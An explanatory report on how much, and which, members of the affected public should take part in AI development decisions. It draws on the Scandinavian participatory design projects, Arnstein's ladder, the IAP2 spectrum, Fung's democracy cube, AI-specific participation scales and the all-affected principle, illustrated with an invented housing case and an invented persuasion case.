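# Deciding How Much the Affected Public Should Take Part in AI Development

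## What public participation in AI development means and what it is for

Public participation in AI development means involving people from outside the organisation that builds or buys an AI system in decisions about that system. It raises the questions of who should have a say in how a developer builds the system and how much say they should have. Town planners, trade unions and environmental lawyers argued over both questions long before anyone put them to AI companies. These questions arise for AI because a fairly small number of engineers, managers and officials make choices that affect people who have never met them and who often do not know that there was a choice to make.

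The *affected public* is everyone whose life a system may change, whether or not they use it. A *user* is someone who operates the system or talks to it. The two groups may barely overlap. For example, recruiters use software that ranks job applicants, but the applicants don't use it. *Stakeholder* is broader than either term and means any person or group that a project may affect or that can influence it, including investors, regulators and the developer's own managers. A firm can therefore consult stakeholders without consulting anyone from the affected public.

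*Participation* is any arrangement by which outsiders inform or make decisions about a system, from an opinion survey to a binding vote. The *level* of participation is how much influence they have over the decision. The *deciding body* is the company, agency or team that would otherwise decide alone. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "unilateral authority". In a *citizens' assembly*, an arrangement often discussed in writing on AI, organisers pick a group by lot to mirror a population, and its members hear evidence, deliberate and then make recommendations or decisions. Selection by lot is called *sortition*, and organisers usually balance it by age, sex, region and similar traits.

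Technology companies have usually used "democratising AI" to mean something other than public participation. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) identify four meanings of the term: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, spreading the profits, and spreading influence over how society governs it. The first three are about access. Stability AI widened access when it released its image generator for anyone to download and modify, but the people whose pictures or livelihoods the tool might affect had no vote on the release. The meanings can also conflict. A public with real influence might want to keep a drug-discovery model away from general use, because the same model can help to design toxins. Seger and colleagues would reserve the word "democratisation" for governance and call the rest "broad accessibility". Participation, as this report uses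 the term, belongs with governance.

### Where the practice comes from

Participatory design, a tradition in which the people who will live or work with a technology help to design it, began in Norwegian factories. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to start its own research on computers at work. The project ran from 1971 to 1973, according to *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994). The initial approach was conventional, with two researchers assigned to study planning systems and report back. But union members found that they could not apply the findings to their daily work, according to Ehn in *Scandinavian Design*. So local unions began choosing the problems, groups of workers met at least twice a week to study them, and the researchers assisted. The most tangible result was a set of "data agreements", a local one in 1974 and a national one in April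 1975. The national agreement required management to tell shop stewards about new computer systems early, before putting its decisions into effect, and in language a non-specialist could follow.

A Swedish successor, DEMOS, ran from 1975 to 1979. One of its sites was a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, where the State Railways wanted to introduce ISA-KLAR, a planning system that broke repairs into steps as small as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. The union had representatives in management's project groups, but Ehn writes that they achieved almost nothing because the question of how the shop should plan its work never reached the agenda. In 1976 the union set up its own inquiry, with fourteen participants and help from the DEMOS researchers. The inquiry concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until the two sides had an agreement, and the central union backed this. Management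 accepted, and repair workers drafted an alternative in which teams rotated jobs and planned their own work. Ehn belonged to the research group, which sided openly with the unions and made no long-term evaluation at Örebro, so his account is better evidence of how the project groups failed than of how well the alternative worked.

The next project, UTOPIA (1981–84), brought newspaper graphics workers together with system designers. Diagrams of information flows didn't help them, but mock-ups did, because the workers could show their craft by doing it. Some mock-ups were just paper boxes standing in for a mouse or a laser printer. Yet Bjerknes and Bratteteig judge that UTOPIA strengthened one skilled trade to the detriment of others in the same building, including the women who typed in the journalists' copy. A design process can fully involve its participants and still leave out much of the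 affected public.

AI developers have mostly taken methods from this tradition, such as workshops, mock-ups and the idea that designers and users have to teach each other. They have adopted less of its politics. Kuhn and Winograd (1996) report in *Participatory Design* that by the mid-1990s the big software companies were coming to accept that one should design with the user, but they had no counterpart to the labour agreements that had given Scandinavian workers significant control over the outcome. Research on AI shows the same gap. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers that described participatory AI projects. All 80 projects let people help shape the user interface. Eight let them influence the model itself, for instance its features or decision thresholds, and none let them conclude that AI was the wrong tool. The last figure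 is partly due to the sample, since a paper had to describe the design of an AI system to be included. But practitioners interviewed by Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) for *Stakeholder Participation in AI* described a similar limit. Where legislation mandated a risk-assessment tool, the public could discuss how to use it but had no opportunity to ask whether it should be used.

The other origin of public participation in AI development is town planning. In the United States, the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964 required "maximum feasible participation" by residents in local anti-poverty programmes. In Britain, a 1968 Act required planning authorities to publicise their surveys and let people comment, and a committee under the MP Arthur Skeffington worked out how to do this. Its report, *People and Planning* (1969), defined participation as an "act of sharing in the formulation of policies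 and proposals". It criticised councils because they tended to show the public plans that were already "almost cut and dried", which made the council look like an antagonist. But it also left the completion of plans to professional staff and considered six weeks long enough for comments, even on a large plan. According to Hansard (1969), Skeffington told Parliament that his report needed no further legislation, only a circular to councils.

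Councils interpreted participation as they liked. Peter Shapely, who introduced a 2014 reprint of the report, describes authorities that used it to hurry plans through and give them legitimacy. Coventry had itself urged the Skeffington Committee to engage the whole public, but it repeatedly postponed a proposed community forum, then rejected it in September 1971, saying it would take up too much of officers' time.

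Environmental law later made the obligation firmer. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, in the official text from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 2005), commits each party to guarantee public participation in environmental decisions, along with access to information and to justice. A digest of the treaty's case law by the EEB (2026), a federation of European environmental groups, covers timing separately, with one heading for participation "when all options are open" and another for participation after construction has started. Planning and environmental law thus pass on to AI an idea that the factory projects lacked, that people can have a right to be heard simply because a decision affects them, without belonging to a workforce or a union. Like the Norwegian agreement of 1975, both require that people be heard while the deciding body can still choose otherwise. They also pass on Skeffington's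 compromise, in which everybody may comment and the professionals decide.

### Reasons for participation, and how much each one asks for

Delgado and colleagues divide the reasons for participation into instrumental ones (participation should lead to a better outcome) and normative ones (including the people affected is right in itself). This division is sound but coarse, because there are at least five separate reasons, and they call for very different amounts of participation.

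Improving a product requires less public participation than the other purposes do. *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, written for developers by Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academic bodies and civil society groups, recommends seeking out people far from the average user, since features that serve them often serve everyone. Captions, for example, help deaf viewers and also anyone in a noisy room. A developer can get this benefit from a modest number of well-chosen testers, without giving up any decisions, and can stop when new sessions turn up nothing new.

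Learning more about the problem is a more demanding aim, because participants may show that the developer has picked the wrong problem. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) gives an example from Denver. Planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents replied that those shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides dropped the education programme and agreed to create credit institutions instead. The residents had no vote, but they could influence the outcome because the planners asked them while the plan could still be dropped. This aim therefore supports early participation by people with varied experience, while allowing the deciding body to make the final decision. It gives no reason to ask participants who know nothing that the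 deciding body does not already know.

Another reason for participation is legitimacy, which concerns people who dislike the result. Seger and colleagues describe it as acceptance that the process was fair and well considered, even without agreement that the decision was best. Legitimacy depends heavily on who took part. A hundred well-informed volunteers may teach a developer plenty, but because they chose themselves, they have only a weak claim to speak for anyone else. This is why there is interest in sortition, which selects participants by lottery. Legitimacy also seems to require that the deciding body say beforehand what it will do with the result, since people can hardly judge a process fair if its sponsor decides afterwards whether it counted. The need for legitimacy does not by itself settle whether the result has to be binding.

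Equal standing is the most demanding reason for participation. On this view, people are entitled to share in decisions about their own lives because they are one another's equals, regardless of what they know. Ovadya and colleagues connect the idea with preventing domination, the condition of living under a power that one cannot check. People remain in that condition if a company can choose when to consult them and whether to listen. Only a share in the decision changes it, which is why Arnstein equated participation with power. One objection is that elections already give citizens equal standing. Two early critics of Skeffington, Peter Levin and David Donnison, thought elected officials were better placed than public forums to negotiate conflicts over plans, and added that it was easy to guess whose voices a forum would hear. The objection is strong when applied to a city, because residents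 can vote the council out, but much weaker when applied to a company that sets rules for people in many countries, most of whom have no vote in the place that regulates it.

Participation can also build trust. Partnership on AI lists consumer loyalty and reputation among companies' motives, and Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes cost a company substantially less than forced reorganisation or a fall in market value after the public loses confidence. But trust alone justifies only as much participation as the public can see. This may tempt companies into *participation-washing*, which means claiming credit for involving the public without giving it influence. Participation-washing can backfire. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven where officials asked a largely hostile crowd for a show of hands on whether it favoured a health clinic, and called this participation in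 planning. Residents were already suspicious after years of similar exercises, and they went on to demand control of the programme.

### Stages of development and two cases

The public can take part at any of six stages of AI development. The developer chooses a problem and decides whether AI is a sensible answer to it, collects and labels data, sets objectives (what the system should aim for and which errors are worst), tests the system, releases it, and monitors it in use. At the first stage people can say whether they want the system at all, during testing they can try to make it fail, and after release they can sit on a panel that reviews complaints. The maker of a general-purpose model goes through these stages first, and each firm that builds a product on the model then goes through them again for that product.

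Suppose a city wants a model to rank applications for emergency housing (the *housing case*). The deciding body is the city's housing department, which answers to an elected council. The law requires any ranking to respect the priority claims of certain groups and forbids discrimination. Within those limits, the department has a good deal of discretion but poor information. Its records are patchy and contain little about people who gave up or never applied, and officials do not know which facts on a form best predict who will come to harm without a place. Residents disagree about whether families with children, the people who have waited longest, or those who are ill and sleeping outside should come first. The department also needs public acceptance, because caseworkers and shelters can work around a ranking they think unjust, and the council can cancel it. The applicants, who have the most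 at stake, have little spare time and often no fixed address.

The *persuasion case*, also invented, builds on an example from Ovadya and colleagues. A company must set rules on how its general-purpose assistant may try to persuade people. It must decide, for example, whether the assistant may argue for one side of a political dispute when a user asks, play on a smoker's fear of death to get him to quit, or help a user wear down a reluctant relative. The relative is also part of the affected public, despite never having used the assistant. The company can measure how persuasive its model is but not how much persuasion is acceptable, and people in different countries disagree about that. Few laws address the question directly. The company has an interest in the answer because it earns money from the assistant, and it can rewrite the rules whenever it releases a new model.

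## Scales for measuring how much participation there is

The housing department could say that the public took part in designing its model whether it held a single public meeting or gave applicants half the seats on the board that approved the ranking. Researchers and practitioners have built scales to tell such arrangements apart. The best known is a ladder that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969, after serving as chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme that gave American cities money to plan the renewal of poor neighbourhoods.

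### Ranking arrangements by power

The ladder has eight rungs, and citizens have more power over the final plan on each higher one. Arnstein described the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, as nonparticipation. In manipulation, officials put people on committees to win their support. In her example, a neighbourhood council signed a proposal for a service centre costing $2 million a year, and nobody told the members that the centre would only refer residents to the same old agencies across town. In therapy, officials try to correct the participants instead of the policy. In one case, a hospital doctor in Pennsylvania sent a sick baby home and the baby died. The local anti-poverty agency invited the father to child-care sessions and did not investigate the hospital.

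On the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation), people can hear and be heard, but nothing obliges officials to act on what they say. Arnstein called these rungs "tokenism". Informing is one-way communication. At a meeting in Providence, black residents objected that the city planned four playgrounds for the white half of their neighbourhood and two for theirs. An official replied with a technical account of land costs that most of the residents could not follow, and they endorsed the plan. In consultation, through surveys and hearings, people answer without knowing their options. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds, but Arnstein doubted they would have ranked playgrounds so high had they known that free health insurance was possible. In placation, residents get seats on a board where officials can outvote them, or they advise while officials keep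 the right to decide.

The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Philadelphia's residents reached partnership by rewriting the participation section of the city's grant application. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, a veto over plans before they went to the city council, and more than $20,000 a month to pay their own organisers and planners. Delegated power means that citizens dominate, as in New Haven, where the neighbourhood that had sat through the show of hands about a health clinic formed a corporation with eleven of the 21 seats on the planning board. Under citizen control, residents run the whole programme, which no Model City allowed because the council always kept final approval. Only about fifteen of the first 75 cities shared significant power, and all but one of those did so because angry residents forced them to.

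Arnstein knew her ladder was crude. She wrote that in real life there might be 150 rungs, and that some practices could occur on any of them. For example, a city might hire residents for their skills or to keep them quiet.

The International Association for Public Participation, a professional body for people who organise participation, offers a gentler scale for planning. Its spectrum (IAP2, 2018) has five steps, each with a promise to the public.

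| Step | What the public does | What the deciding body promises |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Receives balanced, objective information | To keep people informed |
| Consult | Gives feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the feedback influenced the decision |
| Involve | Works with the deciding body throughout | To reflect people's concerns directly in the options, and report on their influence |
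| Collaborate | Helps to develop the options and choose between them | To build the public's advice into the decision "to the maximum extent possible" |
| Empower | Makes the final decision | To carry it out |

The promises are the most useful part, because people can check whether the deciding body kept them. If the housing department says it is consulting applicants, it owes them an account of what their answers changed. Arnstein's consultation rung carries no such duty. But the promise at "collaborate" depends on what the deciding body considers possible. The spectrum also goes straight from advice at that level to a final decision by the public at the next, with no step for an arrangement like Philadelphia's, in which neither side could proceed without the other.

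IAP2 launched the spectrum in 1998 and is now revising it. Earlier in the revision, IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution* (2025) reported that practitioners wanted stronger promises. A working group sent its final recommendations to the international body in late July 2026. According to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), written by a consultant who took part in the discussions, "inform" would no longer count as a level because one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision. The account also says that most agencies could not explain the difference between "involve" and "collaborate". If so, two agencies doing the same thing may well have reported different levels. The international body had not yet adopted the changes when the account appeared.

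### Splitting the ladder into dimensions

Both scales measure participation along a single dimension. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, Fung (2006) argues that a single dimension hides most of what matters, and he replaces it with three, which together form a "democracy cube".

Fung's first dimension, who takes part, runs from expert administrators and elected politicians at the exclusive end to the public at large. Between them, from more to less exclusive, are paid representatives of organised interests, unpaid volunteers with a deep interest in the matter, people chosen at random, open meetings with targeted recruitment, and open meetings without it. The second dimension is how people communicate and decide. They may just listen, state their preferences, or develop those preferences by learning and talking. If the group has to reach a decision, its members may bargain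 and add up their existing preferences, or deliberate towards an agreement based on reasons. Technical experts may also decide by applying their training. The third dimension, authority, runs from none (participants only educate themselves) through influencing public opinion, advising officials and governing jointly with them, to direct power over the decision.

An ordinary public hearing is open to all, but most of those present listen while a few speak, and officials treat what they hear as advice. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people read briefing material and discuss it in groups. The poll may have no more authority than the hearing, so the two would be close together on the ladder. They are far apart in the cube because the poll's participants are more representative and their discussion is better informed.

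Fung's sharper criticism is that Arnstein's scale measures how much influence people have while also implying that they should have more. He thinks the right design depends on what is wrong with the existing decision makers. If officials have merely lost touch with public opinion, a representative and well-informed forum can restore their legitimacy even if it has no formal power. If they are systematically unjust, they will probably ignore advice, so participants need direct authority. His example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where from 1989 a new city government moved decisions about capital spending from the council to open neighbourhood assemblies. Poorer residents were most likely to attend because the money was for things like drains and housing. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75 to 98 per cent, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the assemblies'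 effect from that of everything else the new government did.

When officials lack local knowledge, Fung favours having a small number of committed people share power with them. In Chicago, residents of 280 police beats met their local officers to plan how to tackle crime, tried the plans, and changed them if they failed. On most beats a few residents did much of the work. A group this small represents a neighbourhood poorly, but it is quite good at providing local knowledge, such as which buildings drug dealers use.

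Neither the ladder nor the cube accounts for what the decision is about. Roos (2026), in *It is a sham process with participation*, used both to analyse interviews with 75 residents about municipal planning in the Norwegian Arctic. She found ten forms of participation. Only two gave citizens a chance to influence decisions, and only on matters less relevant to sustainability, the planning law's stated purpose. A city could likewise give housing applicants full control over the wording of the application form but no say in who gets priority.

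### Scales made for AI

Several scales for AI also rank participation along a single line. One runs from inform through consult and partner to empower, and Ovadya and colleagues number theirs from L0 to L5. Nesta's *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation* (2021), a briefing paper from a British innovation foundation, has four categories and relates them to the work of building a model. In *consultation*, people give their views outside the development process, with no guarantee of any effect. In *contribution*, they carry out one necessary task, such as collecting or labelling data, without dealing with the technical team. In *collaboration*, they take part at several points and can question the model or shape the features it uses. In *co-creation*, which the paper also calls co-design, they also help to start and oversee the project.

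Nesta's categories rank participation by how deeply people are involved in the work, while Arnstein's ladder, which looks similar, ranks it by how much power they have over decisions. A person can be deeply involved in work without deciding anything. Placing some possible arrangements for the housing and persuasion cases on each scale shows the difference.

| Arrangement | Arnstein | IAP2 | Fung (authority only) | Nesta |
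|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city surveys applicants about a draft ranking | Consultation | Consult | Advice | Consultation |
| Applicants and officials must agree on the ranking rules | Partnership | Between collaborate and empower | Joint government | Collaboration |
| A citizens' assembly advises the company on persuasion | Placation | Involve or collaborate, depending on the promise | Advice | Consultation |
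| Volunteers label the assistant's replies as fair or manipulative, to train it | No clear rung | No clear step | No clear category | Contribution |

On Nesta's scale, the volunteers rank above the assembly. The volunteers' labels may well change the assistant more than the assembly's advice does, but they apply a definition of "manipulative" that somebody else wrote. A company that reported only its category on the scale could make labeling data look like having a say in how the assistant is governed.

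Nesta's survey of practice found almost no examples of people directly affected by a system acting as co-creators at any stage of building the model. Where co-creation happened, technical teams were usually working with the front-line staff who would operate the tool. According to the *Participatory AI Framework* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, Nesta and its partners first applied the framework with the Red Cross in Nepal and Cameroon. One prototype predicts which non-food supplies households in Nepal will need after a disaster. The other lets Red Cross volunteers in Cameroon check COVID-19 rumours by text message.

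Delgado and colleagues compared nine traditions, from participatory design to the mathematical theory of voting, and drew from them four questions about any project: why it needs participation, what is on the table, who takes part, and in what form. They rate a project on each question separately, without an overall score. The scale runs from consulting people, through including them and collaborating with them, to letting them own the process. The second question addresses the gap that the Norwegian planning study exposed. If residents rank three weightings that the housing department has already drawn up, the department has consulted them, however many reply. If they can add a fourth weighting or reject ranking by computer altogether, they have some control over the agenda.

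The same researchers then used their questions to assess actual projects. They searched computing and AI conference proceedings, first for terms such as "participatory design" and then more broadly, and kept papers that described using participatory methods to design an actual system. Two of them coded the resulting 80 papers by question and mode, and settled disagreements by discussion. Only eight projects involved people with the aim of shaping the system's scope and purpose. Because this figure counts aims, it may overstate what participants achieved. In 74 projects the project leads identified and chose the participants, and just three involved community members throughout. Sixty-eight projects collected preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those did so only once. No project asked participants early on what part they should play in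 the process.

Since all 80 papers described their own work as participatory, AI development in general probably involves less participation. But the sample leaves out policy reports and much work published outside computing, where community-led projects may be more common. The researchers also interviewed twelve of the papers' authors, who mostly blamed time, money and managers for the limited participation. One said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," and added that two hours was better than nothing.

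None of these scales handles substitutes for the affected public well. A project can score well on influence by giving substitutes real power over the design, even if the people it affects have none. The interviews showed that many teams used substitutes and did not ask the affected public at all. Policymakers summarised what users would say, and teachers played the part of children. Some teams trained a model on a person's choices and let it vote in that person's place. One interviewee who had built such a system said that capturing people's priorities was like "trying to hit a moving target", because the priorities shifted while people were answering the questions.

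### Whether a higher level is better

Arnstein equated participation with power, and she meant her ladder to suggest that people should aim for the higher rungs. Each rung records who holds the right to decide, which is a decent guide to influence over many cases but an unreliable one in any single case. In one of her own cases, Denver residents were only on the consultation rung, yet they changed the plan by talking planners out of a consumer education programme. In New Haven, residents had a majority, but the city council still had the last word.

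High levels of participation also burden the participants. Some Model Cities residents attended three to five meetings a week, and many did not know they could claim babysitting or travel expenses. Arnstein listed further objections to community control, namely that it costs more, is less efficient, breaks up public services, and can let local opportunists exploit the poor as readily as outsiders did. She took these arguments seriously, and answered only that every other approach had failed.

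IAP2 treats different levels of participation as legitimate for different decisions, and Delgado and colleagues argue that ownership is not the right goal for every project. They also reject an interviewee's view that any participation is better than none, because a token exercise can harm the participants or take the place of a better one. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) warn in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* that participatory design can reproduce injustice even when the designers mean well.

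The case for the upper rungs is strongest for someone who values participation as a matter of equal standing. Fung's argument does not address that view, because he sets intrinsic reasons aside and considers only what participation accomplishes. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) discuss intrinsic reasons in *Beyond Participatory AI*. They argue that developers exercise a kind of governing power over the people subject to their systems. Like Ovadya and colleagues, they object to domination. They object to it even when it is benevolent, because a developer that may invite or ignore the public as it pleases keeps all the power it had before. They conclude that voluntary participation cannot end domination and that it encourages participation-washing.

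They think legal backing, which they call "participation teeth", would fix this. They point out that the preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions involving outside stakeholders only "when relevant" or "where appropriate", and lets developers and deployers decide when that is. A law could hardly list the right participants for every hospital or housing office, but it could require each project to include an independent person trained to advise on whom to invite and to check what happened to participants' input. Developers would have to disclose that input and show how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

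Maas and Moreno Inglés think that law will not be enough while a few companies own the computing power and other assets on which AI depends. So they also want work on other forms of ownership, such as cooperatives and public bodies that hold digital assets at the most local level possible. This part of the proposal is much less developed, as they concede. It is hard to say exactly which assets an AI system depends on, and a cooperative that rents its computing power from a large company still depends on that company.

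Maas and Moreno Inglés are partly answering the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who doubts that participation in AI is worth the burden. He holds that democracy's heavy burdens are justified where power is coercive or pervasive, or where people are bound together in a cooperative system, and that AI adds nothing new in any of these respects. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, which is itself a form of coercion. That argument is very broad, since nobody can opt out of electricity or accounting software either. It is stronger when applied to particular systems. An applicant for emergency housing has no other city department to go to, and the relative in the persuasion case never agreed to anything. A person who uses the assistant to draft emails, by contrast, can switch to a competitor.

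Their remedy also falls short of their ideal. A right to contest how a developer used one's input guarantees a proper hearing, but the developer still decides, so on the ladder it is a well-protected form of consultation. Still, Arnstein also recognized that protection matters in its own right. In a partnership, she wrote, neither side can change the ground rules alone. Philadelphia's residents had a written agreement and a budget for their own staff. The persuasion company could promise to obey a citizens' assembly, which would put it on the highest step of the spectrum, and then withdraw the promise with its next model. A weaker right that the company could not withdraw might be worth more than that promise.

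None of these scales includes a rule for choosing a level of participation. IAP2 says that the choice depends on goals, time frames, resources and the level of concern, but its five steps don't show how to weigh them. In the housing case, the short time and small budget favour a quick consultation, while the depth of applicants' concern favours a shared decision. Fung comes closest to giving a rule, because he starts with the problem that participation has to fix. But he also finds that no single design serves legitimacy, justice and effectiveness at once, and the housing department has reason to worry about all three. Its need for public acceptance suggests a random sample with no formal power, while its need for applicants' knowledge suggests a few committed people working alongside officials. If past rankings have treated some applicants unjustly, those applicants also need authority over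 the new one.

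## Who should take part, and at which stage

Before the housing department can share a decision, it has to settle whom to share it with. Most answers start from the *all-affected principle*, the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970. He thought it was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could give a say to people in other countries. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

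### Why the principle expands, and how to contain it

Suppose the housing department is deciding whether to replace its first-come, first-served rule with a ranking by medical need. If it adopts the new ranking, the people who have waited longest lose places they would have had. If it keeps the old rule, nothing changes, so on a strictly causal reading the decision affects nobody. But the sick people whom the new ranking would have housed had something at stake. Who counts as affected depends on what the department decides, so it cannot use the principle of including those affected to pick participants beforehand.

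The philosopher Robert Goodin made this point in 2007, as Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible choice could affect. The city could also spend its housing money on buses or send it abroad, so the people who would benefit from those choices would have to be included too. Counting only the choices on the agenda doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide what goes on it. Goodin accepted that, ideally, almost every person alive would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it was made. He conceded that this was not practical and suggested looking for the best feasible approximation.

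Lagerspetz agrees that this is the only coherent reading, and he takes it as a reason to stop using the principle to draw boundaries. If all of humanity cannot decide something, it does not follow that the nation should decide it rather than the town, because whatever ruled out humanity may also rule out the nation. He also worries about including too many people, as when a decision affects a thousand people and a million others may vote on it. Goodin thought this harmless because people with no stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that such people often vote on old prejudices or on preferences about how others should live. The housing department has reason to share his worry, since residents who will never need a shelter may still have strong views about whether drug users deserve a place in one.

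One way to limit the principle is to let many people vote but give their votes different weights. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the more a decision affects a person's interests, relative to everyone else's, the more her vote should count. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and hardly at all to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal fails two to one, and all three people lose what they care about most. If the person with the most at stake has more than half the voting weight each time, all three proposals pass. Angell and Huseby base their argument on personal autonomy, the idea that people should be able to shape their own lives.

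Weighted voting has been used to give the rich more power. Lagerspetz recalls that local elections in Sweden and Finland once gave each voter between one and a hundred votes, depending on the tax they paid, and that such systems were partly justified by the claim that public decisions affected the wealthy more. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money is not necessarily a large stake, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

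Measuring people's stakes is a bigger obstacle. Lagerspetz points out that weighted voting assumes agreement on what the issue is, whose interests it affects, how strongly, and how to balance them fairly, which is mostly what people in politics argue about. To weight applicants' votes, the housing department would have to judge whether a mother sharing one room with three children has more at stake than a man with a heart condition who sleeps in a doorway. It would therefore have to rank the applicants before holding the vote that is meant to decide how to rank them.

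A narrower rule, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say only to people who are subject to a decision. In one version described by Andrić (2020), that means people the decision legally binds. Olympe de Gouges appealed to the same idea during the French Revolution when she argued that women should be able to enter the legislature because they could be sent to the scaffold. This rule would probably include fewer people, though perhaps still many. Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that it too reaches across borders. A state claims the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism, so, on this argument, those foreigners should have a vote on at least those laws.

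The all-subjected principle leaves out too many people when applied to companies. The persuasion company's rules do not legally bind anyone outside the company. Its users have at least agreed to terms of service, but the relative whom a user wears down has agreed to nothing and so would get no say. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, concludes that neither principle fits every case. Fung and Gray summarise her own example, in which she could not vote in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union because she was not a citizen, though the result affected her greatly. She thinks she was entitled to some influence because she contributed to the arrangements that the vote would change, not because the result affected her.

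Lagerspetz keeps a weaker version of the all-affected principle. If a decision significantly affects someone's life, that person normally has a right to be heard, perhaps through a consultation, a complaint, an appeal or a demand for reconsideration. Giving everyone an equal vote needs a further argument, and he finds one only for the modern state, because its government acts in the name of all its citizens. Firms, hospitals and universities often consult affected groups or seat their representatives without giving each person an equal vote. This approach suits the persuasion case quite well. The company owes people in the relative's position some way to be heard, such as a panel of people who have faced that kind of pressure, but it does not have to poll everyone.

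It is not always obvious who has been affected. In a case Fung and Gray describe, the Gates Foundation spent about $100 million on AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant and maternal mortality rose. Some critics blame the grants, which paid far more than the usual wages and may have drawn doctors and nurses out of primary care. If the foundation had consulted only AIDS patients, it would have missed the pregnant women. Fung and Gray suggest using the all-affected principle at least as a tripwire, so that when a decision harms people who had no influence over it, someone looks into why.

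### A sample of the population or the people most affected

The department still has to choose who takes part. It could draw a representative sample of the city's residents by lot, as organisers of citizens' assemblies on AI do, or it could recruit the people with the most at stake, but the two methods would select almost entirely different people.

Suppose that 2,000 of a city's 400,000 adults apply for emergency housing in a year. A random panel of 100 adults would have about a 60% chance of including none of them. The panel would resemble the city in age, income and district, and most of its members would have secure homes. If the organisers sent invitations by post, people without an address would be left out of the draw. The organisers could deliberately recruit more applicants, but the panel would then no longer mirror the city, and someone would have to decide how far it should differ.

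A panel of the most affected would include parents living in a single room, people sleeping outside and people leaving hospital with nowhere to go. It would also include people who gave up before applying, if outreach workers could find them. These members know things that are not in the department's records, such as which question on the form people are afraid to answer truthfully. They also have the strongest claim under the all-affected principle because they are affected more than the rest of the city, like the thousand people in Lagerspetz's example compared with the million.

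But the applicants are also rivals for the same places. If parents held sixty of the hundred seats, they could put families first and leave single people at the bottom, and a panel recruited through a night shelter might do the reverse. The department would shape the ranking by choosing the mix of applicants. Members of a random sample mostly have nothing to gain, so they are better placed to judge between applicants. They also help to pay for the housing, and some of them will need it one day. Other residents may find it easier to accept a ranking from people like themselves than from the people who stand to gain from it. But members who have never been homeless may judge applicants by stereotypes.

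In the housing case, it is probably better to use both groups for different work. Applicants can tell the department what is wrong with its data and its idea of the problem, and a sample can weigh the competing claims after hearing from applicants in person. The persuasion company has less choice, because the people an assistant has helped someone manipulate are not on a list it could recruit from and may not know that it happened. A sample is easier to recruit, although the company still has to decide which countries to draw it from.

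### Ranking the stakeholders

In practice, project teams often make a list of groups and then cut it down. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has a stakeholder analysis for this purpose. Another method comes from Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, a study by an Indian legal think-tank and AI researchers at IIT Madras, a technical university. It sorts stakeholders by four attributes:

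- *Power* is the ability to impose one's will on others.
- *Legitimacy* is influence that seems justified even to the people whose behaviour it affects.
- *Urgency* is how quickly someone's claim needs an answer.
- *Harm* is how badly the project could damage someone's interests.

A group with two or more of these attributes counts as an important stakeholder. Jauhar and colleagues give the example of a court that wants software to predict whether prisoners awaiting trial will commit further crimes. A bad prediction could directly harm the prisoners, and their claim is urgent, so groups able to represent them should take part. Judges have legitimacy because they make the final decision, and experts in prediction have it because they can best assess whether the output is valid. Officials and politicians have power, and may also legitimately represent marginalised groups.

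The method is useful because it makes a team write down its reasons for inviting people, but the example shows how loose it is. Jauhar and colleagues include the judges and the experts even though they mention only legitimacy for them. They admit that the labels are subjective and that project managers or government departments have the authority to decide, so they suggest that a law could define who qualifies. The example also includes organisations capable of representing prisoners, but not the prisoners themselves.

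Power is an odd attribute to reward, because being able to wreck a project does not entitle people to shape it, though inviting them may be prudent. In the housing case, the council and the caseworkers would qualify through power and legitimacy, and the applicants through harm and urgency. The framework would treat these groups as equals, though only the council can cancel the project. Jauhar and colleagues partly correct for this by considering urgency first, expertise second and power last when they decide when someone should join. They also expect powerful groups to get involved regardless.

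### Early or late

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in steering any technology. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they cannot yet tell what it will do. Once its effects are clear, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge favoured choices that people could correct cheaply later, and he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem.

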